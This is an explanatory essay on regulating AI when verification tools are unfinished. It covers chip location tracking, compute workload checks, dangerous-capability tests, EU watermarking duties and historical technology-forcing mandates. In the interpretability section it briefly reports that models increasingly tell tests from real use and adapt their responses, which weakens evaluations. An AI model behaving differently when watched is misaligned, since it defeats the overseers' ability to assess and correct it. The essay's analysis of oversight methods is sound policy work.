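# Regulating AI with verification methods that are not yet available: lock-in, obsolescence and revision

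## What verification methods are, and what it means for one to be unavailable

Many of the rules that governments have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical checks that engineers are still developing. One example is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the bill would require either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States, so that officials can notice when smugglers divert them. The Commerce Department would set the terms. By 9 December the House had put the bill into its final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described Congress as on track to pass the package within days.

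The people closest to the bill disagree about whether the check works. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who once designed computer chips, told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Foster's later claim that Nvidia's own staff privately told him they could do it. That claim rests on Foster's word alone, because Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a critic of the bill, argues that location checks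 are unreliable and would be ineffective at scale.

Most of these statements could be true together. An engineer may mean only that a company can build the feature. The trade group is complaining partly that nobody has tried it, and the critics doubt that it would work reliably across a very large number of chips, some of them held by people trying to cheat. Much of the argument about regulating AI with unfinished tools involves similar differences in meaning, so the terms need careful definitions.

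### Verification methods and readiness

A verification method is a technical or procedural way for an overseer to check whether those bound by a rule are following it. Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification similarly in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report on treaties, as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They distinguish methods that a state can use alone, such as satellite imagery, from methods that need the cooperation of the party under inspection. They expect the first kind to be of little use for rules about computation, because outsiders can't reliably see what a data centre is computing. The overseer therefore has to work with equipment that belongs to the party it is checking.

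A verification method can be simple. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five categories of methods for locating a chip: physical visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of the researchers about the results.

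*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a survey of what experts can and cannot yet check in an AI system, gives the usual reason why verification matters: "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." This is slightly overstated, because some companies obey rules that nobody can check, and tips, intelligence and voluntary disclosures catch some of those that don't. US prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases without any location check on the chips. But Tavenner also reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which suggests how widely people can evade a rule when its overseer relies on such means.

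Readiness is how far anyone has shown a method to work at the scale, cost and resistance to cheating that a particular rule needs, so a method can be ready for one rule but not for another. CSET researchers compared methods by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and a technique that times signals travelling between a chip and trusted servers met all four criteria, and the researchers consider the timing technique seriously limited. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Yet an inventory tool that a smuggler could fool might be good enough for a rule that only requires honest companies to count their stock.

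### Lock-in and obsolescence

Once a government has adopted a verification method, the method can become locked in or obsolete. It is locked in when it stays in use despite being inferior, because replacing it would cost more than the better method would save. It is obsolete when it still runs as designed but can no longer establish the facts the rule depends on.

A locked-in method may work perfectly well. Suppose a law required a certain location circuit inside every exported chip, and engineers later designed a cheaper and more precise one. The old circuit would still report locations correctly, but to replace it, manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and wait for the new ones to spread. Harack and colleagues estimate that a new on-chip mechanism needs several years to reach a meaningful share of all AI computing power. During that time, the regulator would have to run both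 systems. These burdens are switching costs, the extra costs of replacing an installed method beyond the price of the new one. They depend heavily on where the method is installed. Harack and colleagues estimate that verification hardware attached to the network outside the chip might take only several months to design, build and install. A regulator could presumably replace it more easily too.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the clearest case of obsolescence. These are sets of tasks meant to reveal whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems. Axios reported in July 2026 that models were outgrowing the existing tests of their hacking ability (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Such a test still produces a score, but once every model scores near the top, the score no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

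Replacing the test requires no factory or equipment recall, since the evaluator just runs a different one. Developing a new test can be expensive, however. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A research budget can cover this development cost, which has little to do with the cost of switching, but it would do nothing about old circuits in chips that customers already own. A method can also be both obsolete and hard to replace, in which case a regulator keeps paying for a check that no longer provides useful information.

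### Four senses of "not available"

Sometimes a method is unavailable because nobody has invented it. For example, a government that buys an advanced chip might want to confirm that it contains no hidden circuit. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible at present to check a chip's entire structure, because the techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. Funding and deadlines may help produce a workable method, but they can't guarantee one.

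Other methods exist only in a laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one that uses the electric current a processor draws to check whether it is doing the work its owner declared. The measurements come from one type of Nvidia processor, with sensing hardware from the company Amodo Design. Conditions in a working data centre are much less controlled than on a test bench, and the operator may have reasons to hide things. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the problem of concealment in related methods. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing jobs when the cloud provider cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise one job as another. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads its training across several providers. Measuring power consumption does not solve the problem,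 because a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as a training run.

A method may also work, but not yet at the scale a rule needs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips alone, and smugglers are especially unlikely to install the software.

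Finally, a method may work, yet one or both sides may not trust it. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, lets one party run an agreed program on another party's private data and see only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, and Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that others could use the approach at scale today. Harack thinks it is probably secure enough for commercial models. It may not be secure enough for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power. The inspected party's main worry is that the checking device might spy on it. That suspicion would be extremely hard to dispel if the device were a new mechanism inside a chip, because manufacturers guard their chip designs closely.

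Methods do not all become available in these senses in the same order. Confidential computing is already built into chips on the market, so it has reached scale before being trusted to protect state secrets.

Interpretability is the attempt to read a model's internal workings instead of only watching what it does. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* notes that researchers can partially explain neural networks, for instance by visualising the numerical weights that a model has learned. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that overseers want deeper access to models because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and adapt their responses, which weakens any evaluation that looks only at outputs. This is a good reason to want interpretability, but it doesn't show that the method is ready to use.

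The other is the detection of AI-generated content. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research, and found many of the necessary techniques underdeveloped or missing. They listed tools for tracing the origin and authenticity of AI-generated content as an open research need. One obstacle is that a hidden mark can identify only the output of generators whose makers chose to add it.

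| Verification method | What the overseer wants to know | In what sense it is unavailable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | Working, but not at scale; resistance to cheating in dispute | Two of the methods that CSET reviewed meet its criteria, one with serious limitations (Tavenner, 2026) |
| Checks on data-centre workloads | What the processors are computing | Mostly laboratory stage; untested against deliberate evasion | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026); *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) |
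| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | In use, but losing their power; some harder tests do not exist yet | Axios (2026); Apollo Research (2026) |
| Interpretability | What is going on inside a model | Laboratory stage, with partial explanations only; outside evaluators generally lack the access | *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*; Harack (2026) on access |
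| Detection of AI-generated content | Whether AI made a given text, image or recording | Tools for tracing origin still an open research need in 2024 | Reuel and colleagues (2024) |

Capability tests fit the four senses badly. Overseers had usable tests and are losing them, so readiness can fall as well as rise.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre workloads, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate concerns systems that nobody has built at full size. It is in years of effort rather than calendar years, so a legislator cannot treat it as a date. They expect AI computation to stay largely unverifiable without the political will to build the infrastructure.

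### The levels at which a rule can sit

How much an unready method matters depends partly on which legal text mentions it, because some texts are far easier to change than others.

A statute is the hardest to change, because changing it takes a vote of the legislature. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024. The Chip Security Act's sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and were still waiting for it to become law 19 months later. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which gives sponsors a regular opening, but opponents can prepare for it too. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to strip a similar chip measure from that year's bill, according to The Business Times.

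Agencies write regulations under powers the legislature has given them. This commonly takes many months and includes a round of public comment, but agencies can sometimes move much faster. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of AI chips to certain foreign data centres through an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department announced a rule on remote access to such chips on 16 November and put it into force on 19 November, giving data centres already over its limit until 17 February 2027 to comply (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). US agencies have unusual freedom in export control, so three days is closer to the minimum than to the usual time.

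Technical standards set out procedures in detail, such as how to run a test and report its result. Committees of experts, many from industry, write them by consensus within standards bodies, which commonly takes years. A standard is usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. The AI Act does so in a passage that Reuel and colleagues quote, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act creates this duty, but most of the detail on how to meet it has to come from other sources.

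Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads its rules or how to comply with them. The agency can revise it alone, sometimes within days, but guidance normally creates no new duties. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a statement that served a similar purpose, whatever its exact legal form. The bureau confirmed that existing rules required licences for advanced chips sold to any subsidiary, anywhere, of a company headquartered in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Quick clarifications invite such disputes because they don't settle what the rule meant before they were issued.

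Some instruments fall between these levels. Canada's directive on automated decision-making binds government bodies but is not a statute, and *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* reports that the government has reviewed and amended it three times since 2019. Easy revision has a drawback, because an agency that can adopt a better method in three days can drop a good one just as fast. Slow revision risks keeping a method that no longer works, especially if the method ages quickly. If a legislature wrote a particular hacking test into a statute and needed three years to amend it, the test could be useless for most of that time but still be required by law.

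## How legal texts refer to technical methods

Instead of naming the test in its statute, the legislature in that example could have stated the result it wanted, required whatever was technically feasible, referred to a published standard, or told an agency to keep a list of acceptable tests. The choice determines who finally decides whether a firm has complied, and each wording causes different problems when the technology is unfinished.

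Suppose a legislature has decided that AI-generated images must be detectable. Its drafters could write the duty in five ways (the watermark, the standard and the figures here are fictional):

| Form | The duty as a drafter might write it |
|---|---|
| Named-method rule | Providers shall embed the AlphaMark watermark, version 2, in every image their systems generate. |
| Performance requirement | Providers shall offer a free detector that recognises 99% of their systems' images after cropping, compression or a screenshot, and wrongly flags no more than one other image in 10,000. |
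| Feasibility clause | Providers shall make their systems' images detectable as far as is technically feasible, having regard to the state of the art. |
| Reference to an outside standard | Providers shall mark their systems' images in accordance with Standard 5000 of the national standards body. |
| List of approved methods | Providers shall mark their systems' images by a method on the list that the agency publishes and keeps up to date. |

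### Who decides, and what a firm must prove

When a statute specifies the method a firm must use, the firm can plan its product with certainty. It only has to prove that it embeds AlphaMark, and an inspector can check this by running a few images through a reader. But if someone releases a free tool that strips AlphaMark, a provider that keeps using it still complies even though its marks no longer survive, and would break the law by switching to a better watermark.

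A performance requirement lets the firm choose the technique but makes it prove the result by measurement. Whoever designs the test then holds most of the power, because the score depends heavily on which images are tested and how much the tester alters them. Lawmakers may also require a result that nobody can achieve. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) argue in *Watermarking* that no strong watermark for text can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. If a statute demanded 99% detection against such people, no text generator could lawfully stay on the market, and the regulator would probably stop enforcing the rule.

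Under a feasibility clause, the firm first judges what is possible. A regulator may dispute that judgement, and a court has the final say. The firm must show that it did what available technology allowed. It doesn't have to do the impossible, but no one can say in advance exactly what the law requires. The firm also knows its own systems far better than the regulator does, so officials may find it hard to rebut a claim that a measure was infeasible.

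When a law refers to an outside standard, the committee that writes the standard decides which technical methods are acceptable. Firms must show that they conform to it, often with a certificate. If the committee is late, firms cannot tell how to meet their legal duty, a problem that contributed to delays in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. If the committee later revises the standard, lawyers have to work out whether the law refers to the old edition or the new one.

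When a legal text relies on a list of approved methods, the agency decides which methods qualify. A firm that uses a listed method has little more to prove, while a firm with a new method must persuade the agency to add it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps such a list in its children's privacy rule, which sets out acceptable ways for a website to obtain a parent's consent, such as a signed form or a card payment. Companies can apply to the FTC for approval of other methods. In 2024 it rejected an application for software that estimates a person's age from their face, because it wanted to see test results that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet published, but it left the applicants free to reapply. If an agency lacks staff or evidence, its list will become outdated, and a closed list would then exclude better methods. The FTC's rule limits this problem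 by also accepting unlisted methods that meet a general test of reliability.

### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

The EU has enacted a version of the duty in the table, with a feasibility clause. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the outputs in a form that software can read and to make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers must take into account the limitations of each type of content, "the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards may reflect.

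The feasibility wording appears only in the second sentence, where it qualifies how good the marking has to be. The duty to mark has no such qualification, so on a plain reading a provider cannot skip marking because it is difficult.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what "technically feasible" and "state of the art" mean in the AI Act, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A solution is technically feasible if providers could implement it with current technology, so they need not use anything that is "not yet developed or available on the market". Feasibility does not depend on a particular provider's resources. The state of the art means what practitioners accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include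 experimental research. Providers have to keep up with good practice as it improves.

This reading protects firms from having to invent new methods, but it also gives them little reason to try. No one has a duty to use a better watermark until it has left the laboratory, reached the market and become accepted practice. Large providers have much influence over what becomes accepted practice.

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and firms may choose to sign. According to the code, no single technique meets all four requirements in most cases. Signatories must therefore mark images, audio and video in two ways. They must attach digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident record stored in the file, and embed an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which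 should remain if the metadata is lost, for instance after a screenshot.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone, and it exempts very short text from marking. Passages longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, must carry a watermark, even though it may be less reliable than in very long text. Because weak detectors can mislead people, providers may restrict the text detector to verified experts such as fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. Ordinary readers may therefore have no way to check a passage. A feasibility clause lets a government bring a rule into force before the method is ready, but it also weakens the rule.

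The code also requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates, but it gives no figure for "low". Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and the authorities may review the results. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that researchers have already published test protocols and benchmarks. No authority has yet adopted one. Article 50 does not require a shared protocol or an independent audit, so a provider can largely choose both its mark and how to test it.

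Delbianco and colleagues propose a way to make this easier to check without demanding the impossible. A provider would obtain a certificate before release, based on a profile of its watermark's robustness. Its detector would issue signed reports, and the provider would recalibrate the detector after release. The provider would then answer for a stated level of robustness instead of a general promise that its watermarks last. This seems to suit a method with known limits better, though someone must still decide what level is good enough.

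The voluntary code becomes a benchmark even for firms that do not sign it. These firms can comply by other means, but the European Commission expects them to explain their measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. They can also expect more requests for information.

The open-ended clause now has features of the other four forms. The code names two methods but lets a signatory replace them with another technique that performs at least as well, which is a performance requirement. For metadata, it tells signatories to adopt established standards. It also mentions a possible EU repository of technologies that officials have assessed as compliant, which would work much like a list of approved methods. Because the statute names no technique, officials can change most of this without amending the statute.

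The experts' code and the guidelines both arrived late. The final code appeared on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The guidelines followed on 20 July, 13 days before the duty took effect on 2 August. Systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that fail to comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

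Most large developers have chosen the safer route of signing the code. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, because the industry had no interoperability standards, except for signed metadata, when the code came out.

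### "Reasonable steps" in Australia

Australia's parliament used wording similar to the feasibility clause for another unfinished method, online age checking. In late November 2024 it passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act, which requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The government had commissioned a trial of age-checking technology, but the final report came out about nine months after the vote. The Act gave the government at most a year to bring the duty into force, whatever the trial found, and the duty took effect on 10 December 2025.

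The loose wording made that order of events workable, because parliament would have been guessing if it had named a method. The trial found that age checks could work but that no single method suited every service. Age estimates from faces were less reliable for people close to the age limit, for whom accuracy matters most under this law. Parliament did place one limit on methods, by forbidding platforms to make government identification the only way for users to prove their age.

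For most of the year before the duty began, though, platforms had to prepare without knowing what their regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, would consider reasonable. The Commissioner published guidance in September 2025, less than three months before the start. The guidance ruled out relying only on users to state their own age, but did not require platforms to check every user's age. A platform has to defend the steps it took, and a child getting through does not by itself prove a breach. If a court finds the steps inadequate, it can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

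Whether a check is "reasonable" depends on more than whether it is "feasible". A technically possible check may be unreasonable because it collects too much personal data. The word "reasonable" lets the regulator expect more as age checks improve, and also gives platforms more grounds to argue that they have already done enough.

### Three American proposals on model evaluations

Three US federal proposals of late 2026, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would base oversight of the most capable AI models on evaluations. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. This approach is closest to the approved-list form, since the statute would require evaluation and an agency would decide what that involves. The agency could presumably replace an outdated test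 without going back to Congress.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent verification organisations would assess models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Without a binding standard, a developer might have little to prove except that a verifier had examined its model.

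Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. An inconclusive evaluation could therefore keep a harmless model off the market, or put pressure on officials to approve a dangerous one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards. This resembles a performance requirement for which an agency specifies the required result later. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to observe limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need an agreed way to measure capability.

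*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is hard. A system that screens job applicants has a defined task and a limited range of inputs. Its predictions can be compared with known outcomes, so different evaluators can repeat the test and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its benchmark scores are often weak evidence of how it will perform in real use. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, two competent verifiers might therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. Government testers would avoid that conflict, but their tests could still miss the harm the standard is supposed to prevent.

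The choice of tester also affects how soon the duty works in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint with a similar requirement, argued that evaluation before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It noted that private assessors would have to start from scratch, whereas government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. CAISI could use that time to build better tests, but developers would also release several generations of models.

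### The argument over technology-neutral wording

A technology-neutral rule, like a performance requirement or a feasibility clause, does not specify a technique. Supporters of such rules argue that lawmakers are poor at predicting technology and slow to correct their mistakes. Dickinson (2026) warns in *Law Proofing the Future* that premature regulation can lock in early designs and entrench established firms. Agencies may then leave outdated rules in place because the procedures for changing them have become so burdensome.

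The legal scholar Dan Burk argued in a 2016 article, *Perverse Innovations*, that some inventors respond to a rule by designing products that satisfy its text while defeating its purpose. Makers of designer drugs, for example, slightly alter a banned molecule to produce one that is not on the banned list. A provider subject to the AlphaMark rule might have its system send drawing instructions to the user's browser, and then argue that the system never generated an image. A rule about results leaves less room for this, because the viewer ends up with an undetectable picture wherever it was generated. Firms can still game a performance requirement by designing for the test, so neutral wording reduces the problem without removing it.

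Dickinson goes further and would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, which predates AI and has no technical content to go out of date. General law works reasonably well for punishing a swindler who used a fake photograph, but it does much less for the person looking at the photograph, who needs a mark that somebody embedded beforehand. It also gives a provider little reason to embed one if courts hold only the swindler responsible.

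The main objection to neutral wording is that it can leave a duty too vague to follow or enforce. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that Article 50(2)'s neutrality, together with the lack of standards for AI outputs, left providers without a clear way to comply. The paper read the article as requiring a mark that people can understand and machines can read. Four months later, the European Commission took the narrower view that the mark need only be machine-readable and that the detector must give a result people can understand. A provider that followed the paper's reading would have built a different product. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) tried to turn the Act's four quality requirements into technical criteria, but left the evaluation of interoperability to future work.

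The code has since resolved much of this complaint, at least for firms that sign it. But it appeared 53 days before the duty began and almost two years after the Act entered into force, so providers who designed their marking early had to guess. Neutral wording leaves the choice of method for another body to make later. If that body is competent and finishes in time, the law gets a specific rule that officials can replace fairly easily; otherwise, firms make the choice themselves. Dickinson also warns that informal guidance, such as the codes and guidelines used to fill the gap, can escape the public scrutiny that legislation receives.

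Even a vague duty like this can be enforced in clear cases. A regulator can act against the provider of an image generator that adds no marks at all, since no plausible reading of Article 50(2) permits that. Enforcement is harder when a provider's marks survive some edits but not others. Without an agreed test or error rate, it would be hard for a regulator to prove a breach or for a careful provider to prove compliance.

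## Requiring a method before it works

Under the European Commission's reading of Article 50(2), firms do not have to use anything that is not yet on the market. Legislators sometimes do the opposite and set a deadline for something no one can yet do, to get it developed. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes such a technology-forcing rule as a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. The regulator imposes it so that firms bear costs their products would otherwise impose on other people.

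The best-known success is the catalytic converter, which US carmakers adopted in the 1970s to clean exhaust gases. Three later American mandates have gone much less well: scanning shipping containers, detecting drunk drivers and stamping identifying marks on gun cartridges. These are closer to the AI case than the converter is, because each requires checking what people are doing.

### How a deadline can produce a technology

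The legislature starts by setting a target and a date. The target is usually a result, because the legislature can hardly name a technique that does not exist. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on emissions without specifying a device, so firms could develop their own or license someone else's (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016).

Each firm then chooses between investing in the technology and lobbying for a weaker rule. Suppose developing a device would cost a firm $200 million, and missing the deadline would cost it $1 billion in lost sales. If the firm is sure the government will enforce the deadline, it should invest. If it thinks the chance of enforcement is only one in ten, its expected loss from doing nothing is $100 million, and lobbying might reduce that.

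A firm that meets the target shows that it is achievable, which makes regulators more likely to enforce it against every firm. The industry may therefore do best if no firm tries very hard. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Independent suppliers have the opposite incentive, because a binding rule creates a market for their product.

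As the deadline approaches, an agency has to judge whether firms can meet the target. If the law allows waivers, the agency grants or refuses one, and the losing side can usually go to court. Firms' expectations about this stage affect how much they invest years earlier. They will discount a penalty so severe that no government would impose it, and if a waiver is easy to get, they can rely on getting one instead of meeting the target.

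### The catalytic converter

Federal law in the 1960s tied car emission limits to what was already feasible, and the technology improved slowly. On 31 December 1970, Congress instead required that 1975 models emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than was allowed for 1970 models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and prescribed how to test for them. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

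Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, but carmakers did not work seriously on a mass-market version until the Act passed.

Congress also let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". Four conditions had to hold: a suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, the firms had tried in good faith to meet the limits, the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available, and neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that it was. Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972. The EPA refused them all in May, and four of them sued.

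The evidence was thin, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Carmakers and suppliers had tested 500 vehicles, but only one had met the limits and none had run the full 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore predicted emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying emissions from each company's vehicles at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor".

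The result depended heavily on that factor. The EPA used an average of 0.80 for Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, and it had not explained why they would not deteriorate. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.40 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.32 grams per mile at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor and pass, but by the Academy's factor it would emit 1.0 gram per mile, more than twice the limit.

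In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. It agreed that the agency could predict progress without waiting for a finished device. But the only real measurements supported the carmakers, so the EPA had to show that its predictions were reliable. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a one-year delay could do severe economic damage, while an unnecessary delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars.

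The court did not believe the EPA would ever carry out its ultimate threat of shutting down the car industry, because about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars. If one large company failed to meet the limits, the government would probably relax them at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had taken the law most seriously. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the controls of the time made cars drive worse, so Ford would have been selling cleaner but less appealing cars against a rival that had done less. The court argued that an early, limited waiver would make the strict limits that followed easier to enforce.

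On 11 April 1973 the EPA suspended the 1975 limits for a year and set looser interim ones. White (1973), in *The auto pollution muddle*, called this a compromise that all parties promptly condemned. Carmakers still introduced catalytic converters in 1975, and a statement in the Congressional Record that year credited them with achieving 83% of the final goal. Congress and the EPA then delayed the final limits again. The three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, arrived in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The law worked, but about five years later than Congress had intended.

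### Who knows what is feasible

The case also shows how hard it is for an agency to judge feasibility when the firms that know most about it gain by denying it. Most of the EPA's data came from carmakers' own test programmes. The EPA's Administrator complained that the companies often failed to describe the car tested or explain the adjustments they had made, and seldom repeated a test that gave an odd result.

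Firms can also leave regulators with little evidence by not trying. Because GM had concentrated on another type of catalyst, the EPA had no results from GM cars fitted with the type it considered most effective. It had to combine emissions data from GM engines without converters with performance data from converters tested mainly on Fords. A company in GM's position can truthfully report that it has no working system, even if that is because it chose the wrong design or did not work very hard. The good-faith condition was meant to catch deliberate delay, but the EPA did not rule on it in 1972.

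The agency had some ways around this problem. It subpoenaed eight other carmakers and the companies that made catalysts and reactors, whose commercial interests differed from those of the applicants. It could compare one carmaker's results with another's, and it had the Academy's independent study. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA built up its own knowledge through technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975. None of this settled the matter. The Academy found that the necessary technology was not yet available, but also that the larger manufacturers might possibly succeed under certain conditions, so both sides could quote it.

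Courts are even less able than agencies to judge such technical questions. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back, but wrote that he did not know enough to decide whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its method before deciding. That seems sensible, since the companies' engineers are more likely than judges to find a bad assumption.

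An industry with a stake in avoiding a requirement may still be right that it is infeasible. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an advocacy group's collection of industry warnings, includes a prediction that fitting catalytic converters to all of GM's 1975 models could conceivably halt the company's entire production. Production did not halt, but the EPA suspended the original 1975 limits, so nobody can now find out whether they were achievable on time. Congress faces a similar difficulty in judging whether chip tracking is feasible, because the industry that calls it potentially infeasible also knows the most about the chips.

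### Three mandates that stalled

In 2006 Congress ordered a pilot project to find out whether foreign ports could scan every shipping container bound for the United States. The *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System* lists the questions the pilot had to answer, including whether the available technology was reliable. In August 2007 Congress required ports to scan all US-bound containers by July 2012. The Heritage Foundation's *100 Percent Cargo Container Scanning*, which opposed the mandate, points out that Congress passed it before the pilot had taken place.

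By October 2009 US Customs and Border Protection still had no plan to scan containers at all ports and had not analysed whether this was feasible, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Heavy Duty Trucking's *GAO* (2009) reports that Customs had not managed to keep scanning even 5% of containers at the larger ports. Janet Napolitano, who headed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told senators that meeting the deadline would require more staff, the redesign of many ports and technologies that "do not currently exist".

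The law let DHS extend the deadline by two years at a time under certain conditions. FreightWaves reports that the department thought two of these conditions could apply to every foreign port: scanning would significantly disrupt trade, and the equipment could not adequately flag suspicious contents automatically. DHS moved the deadline to 2014, and a new secretary who strongly opposed the mandate then moved it to 2016.

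This law put pressure on the wrong party. No manufacturer stood to lose sales if the deadline was missed. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* explains that the duty fell on a department that had resisted the law from the start and had no legal power over the foreign ports. The same department decided whether to grant the extensions, so it had an interest in finding the task infeasible, although GAO's auditors also concluded that nobody had shown it was feasible.

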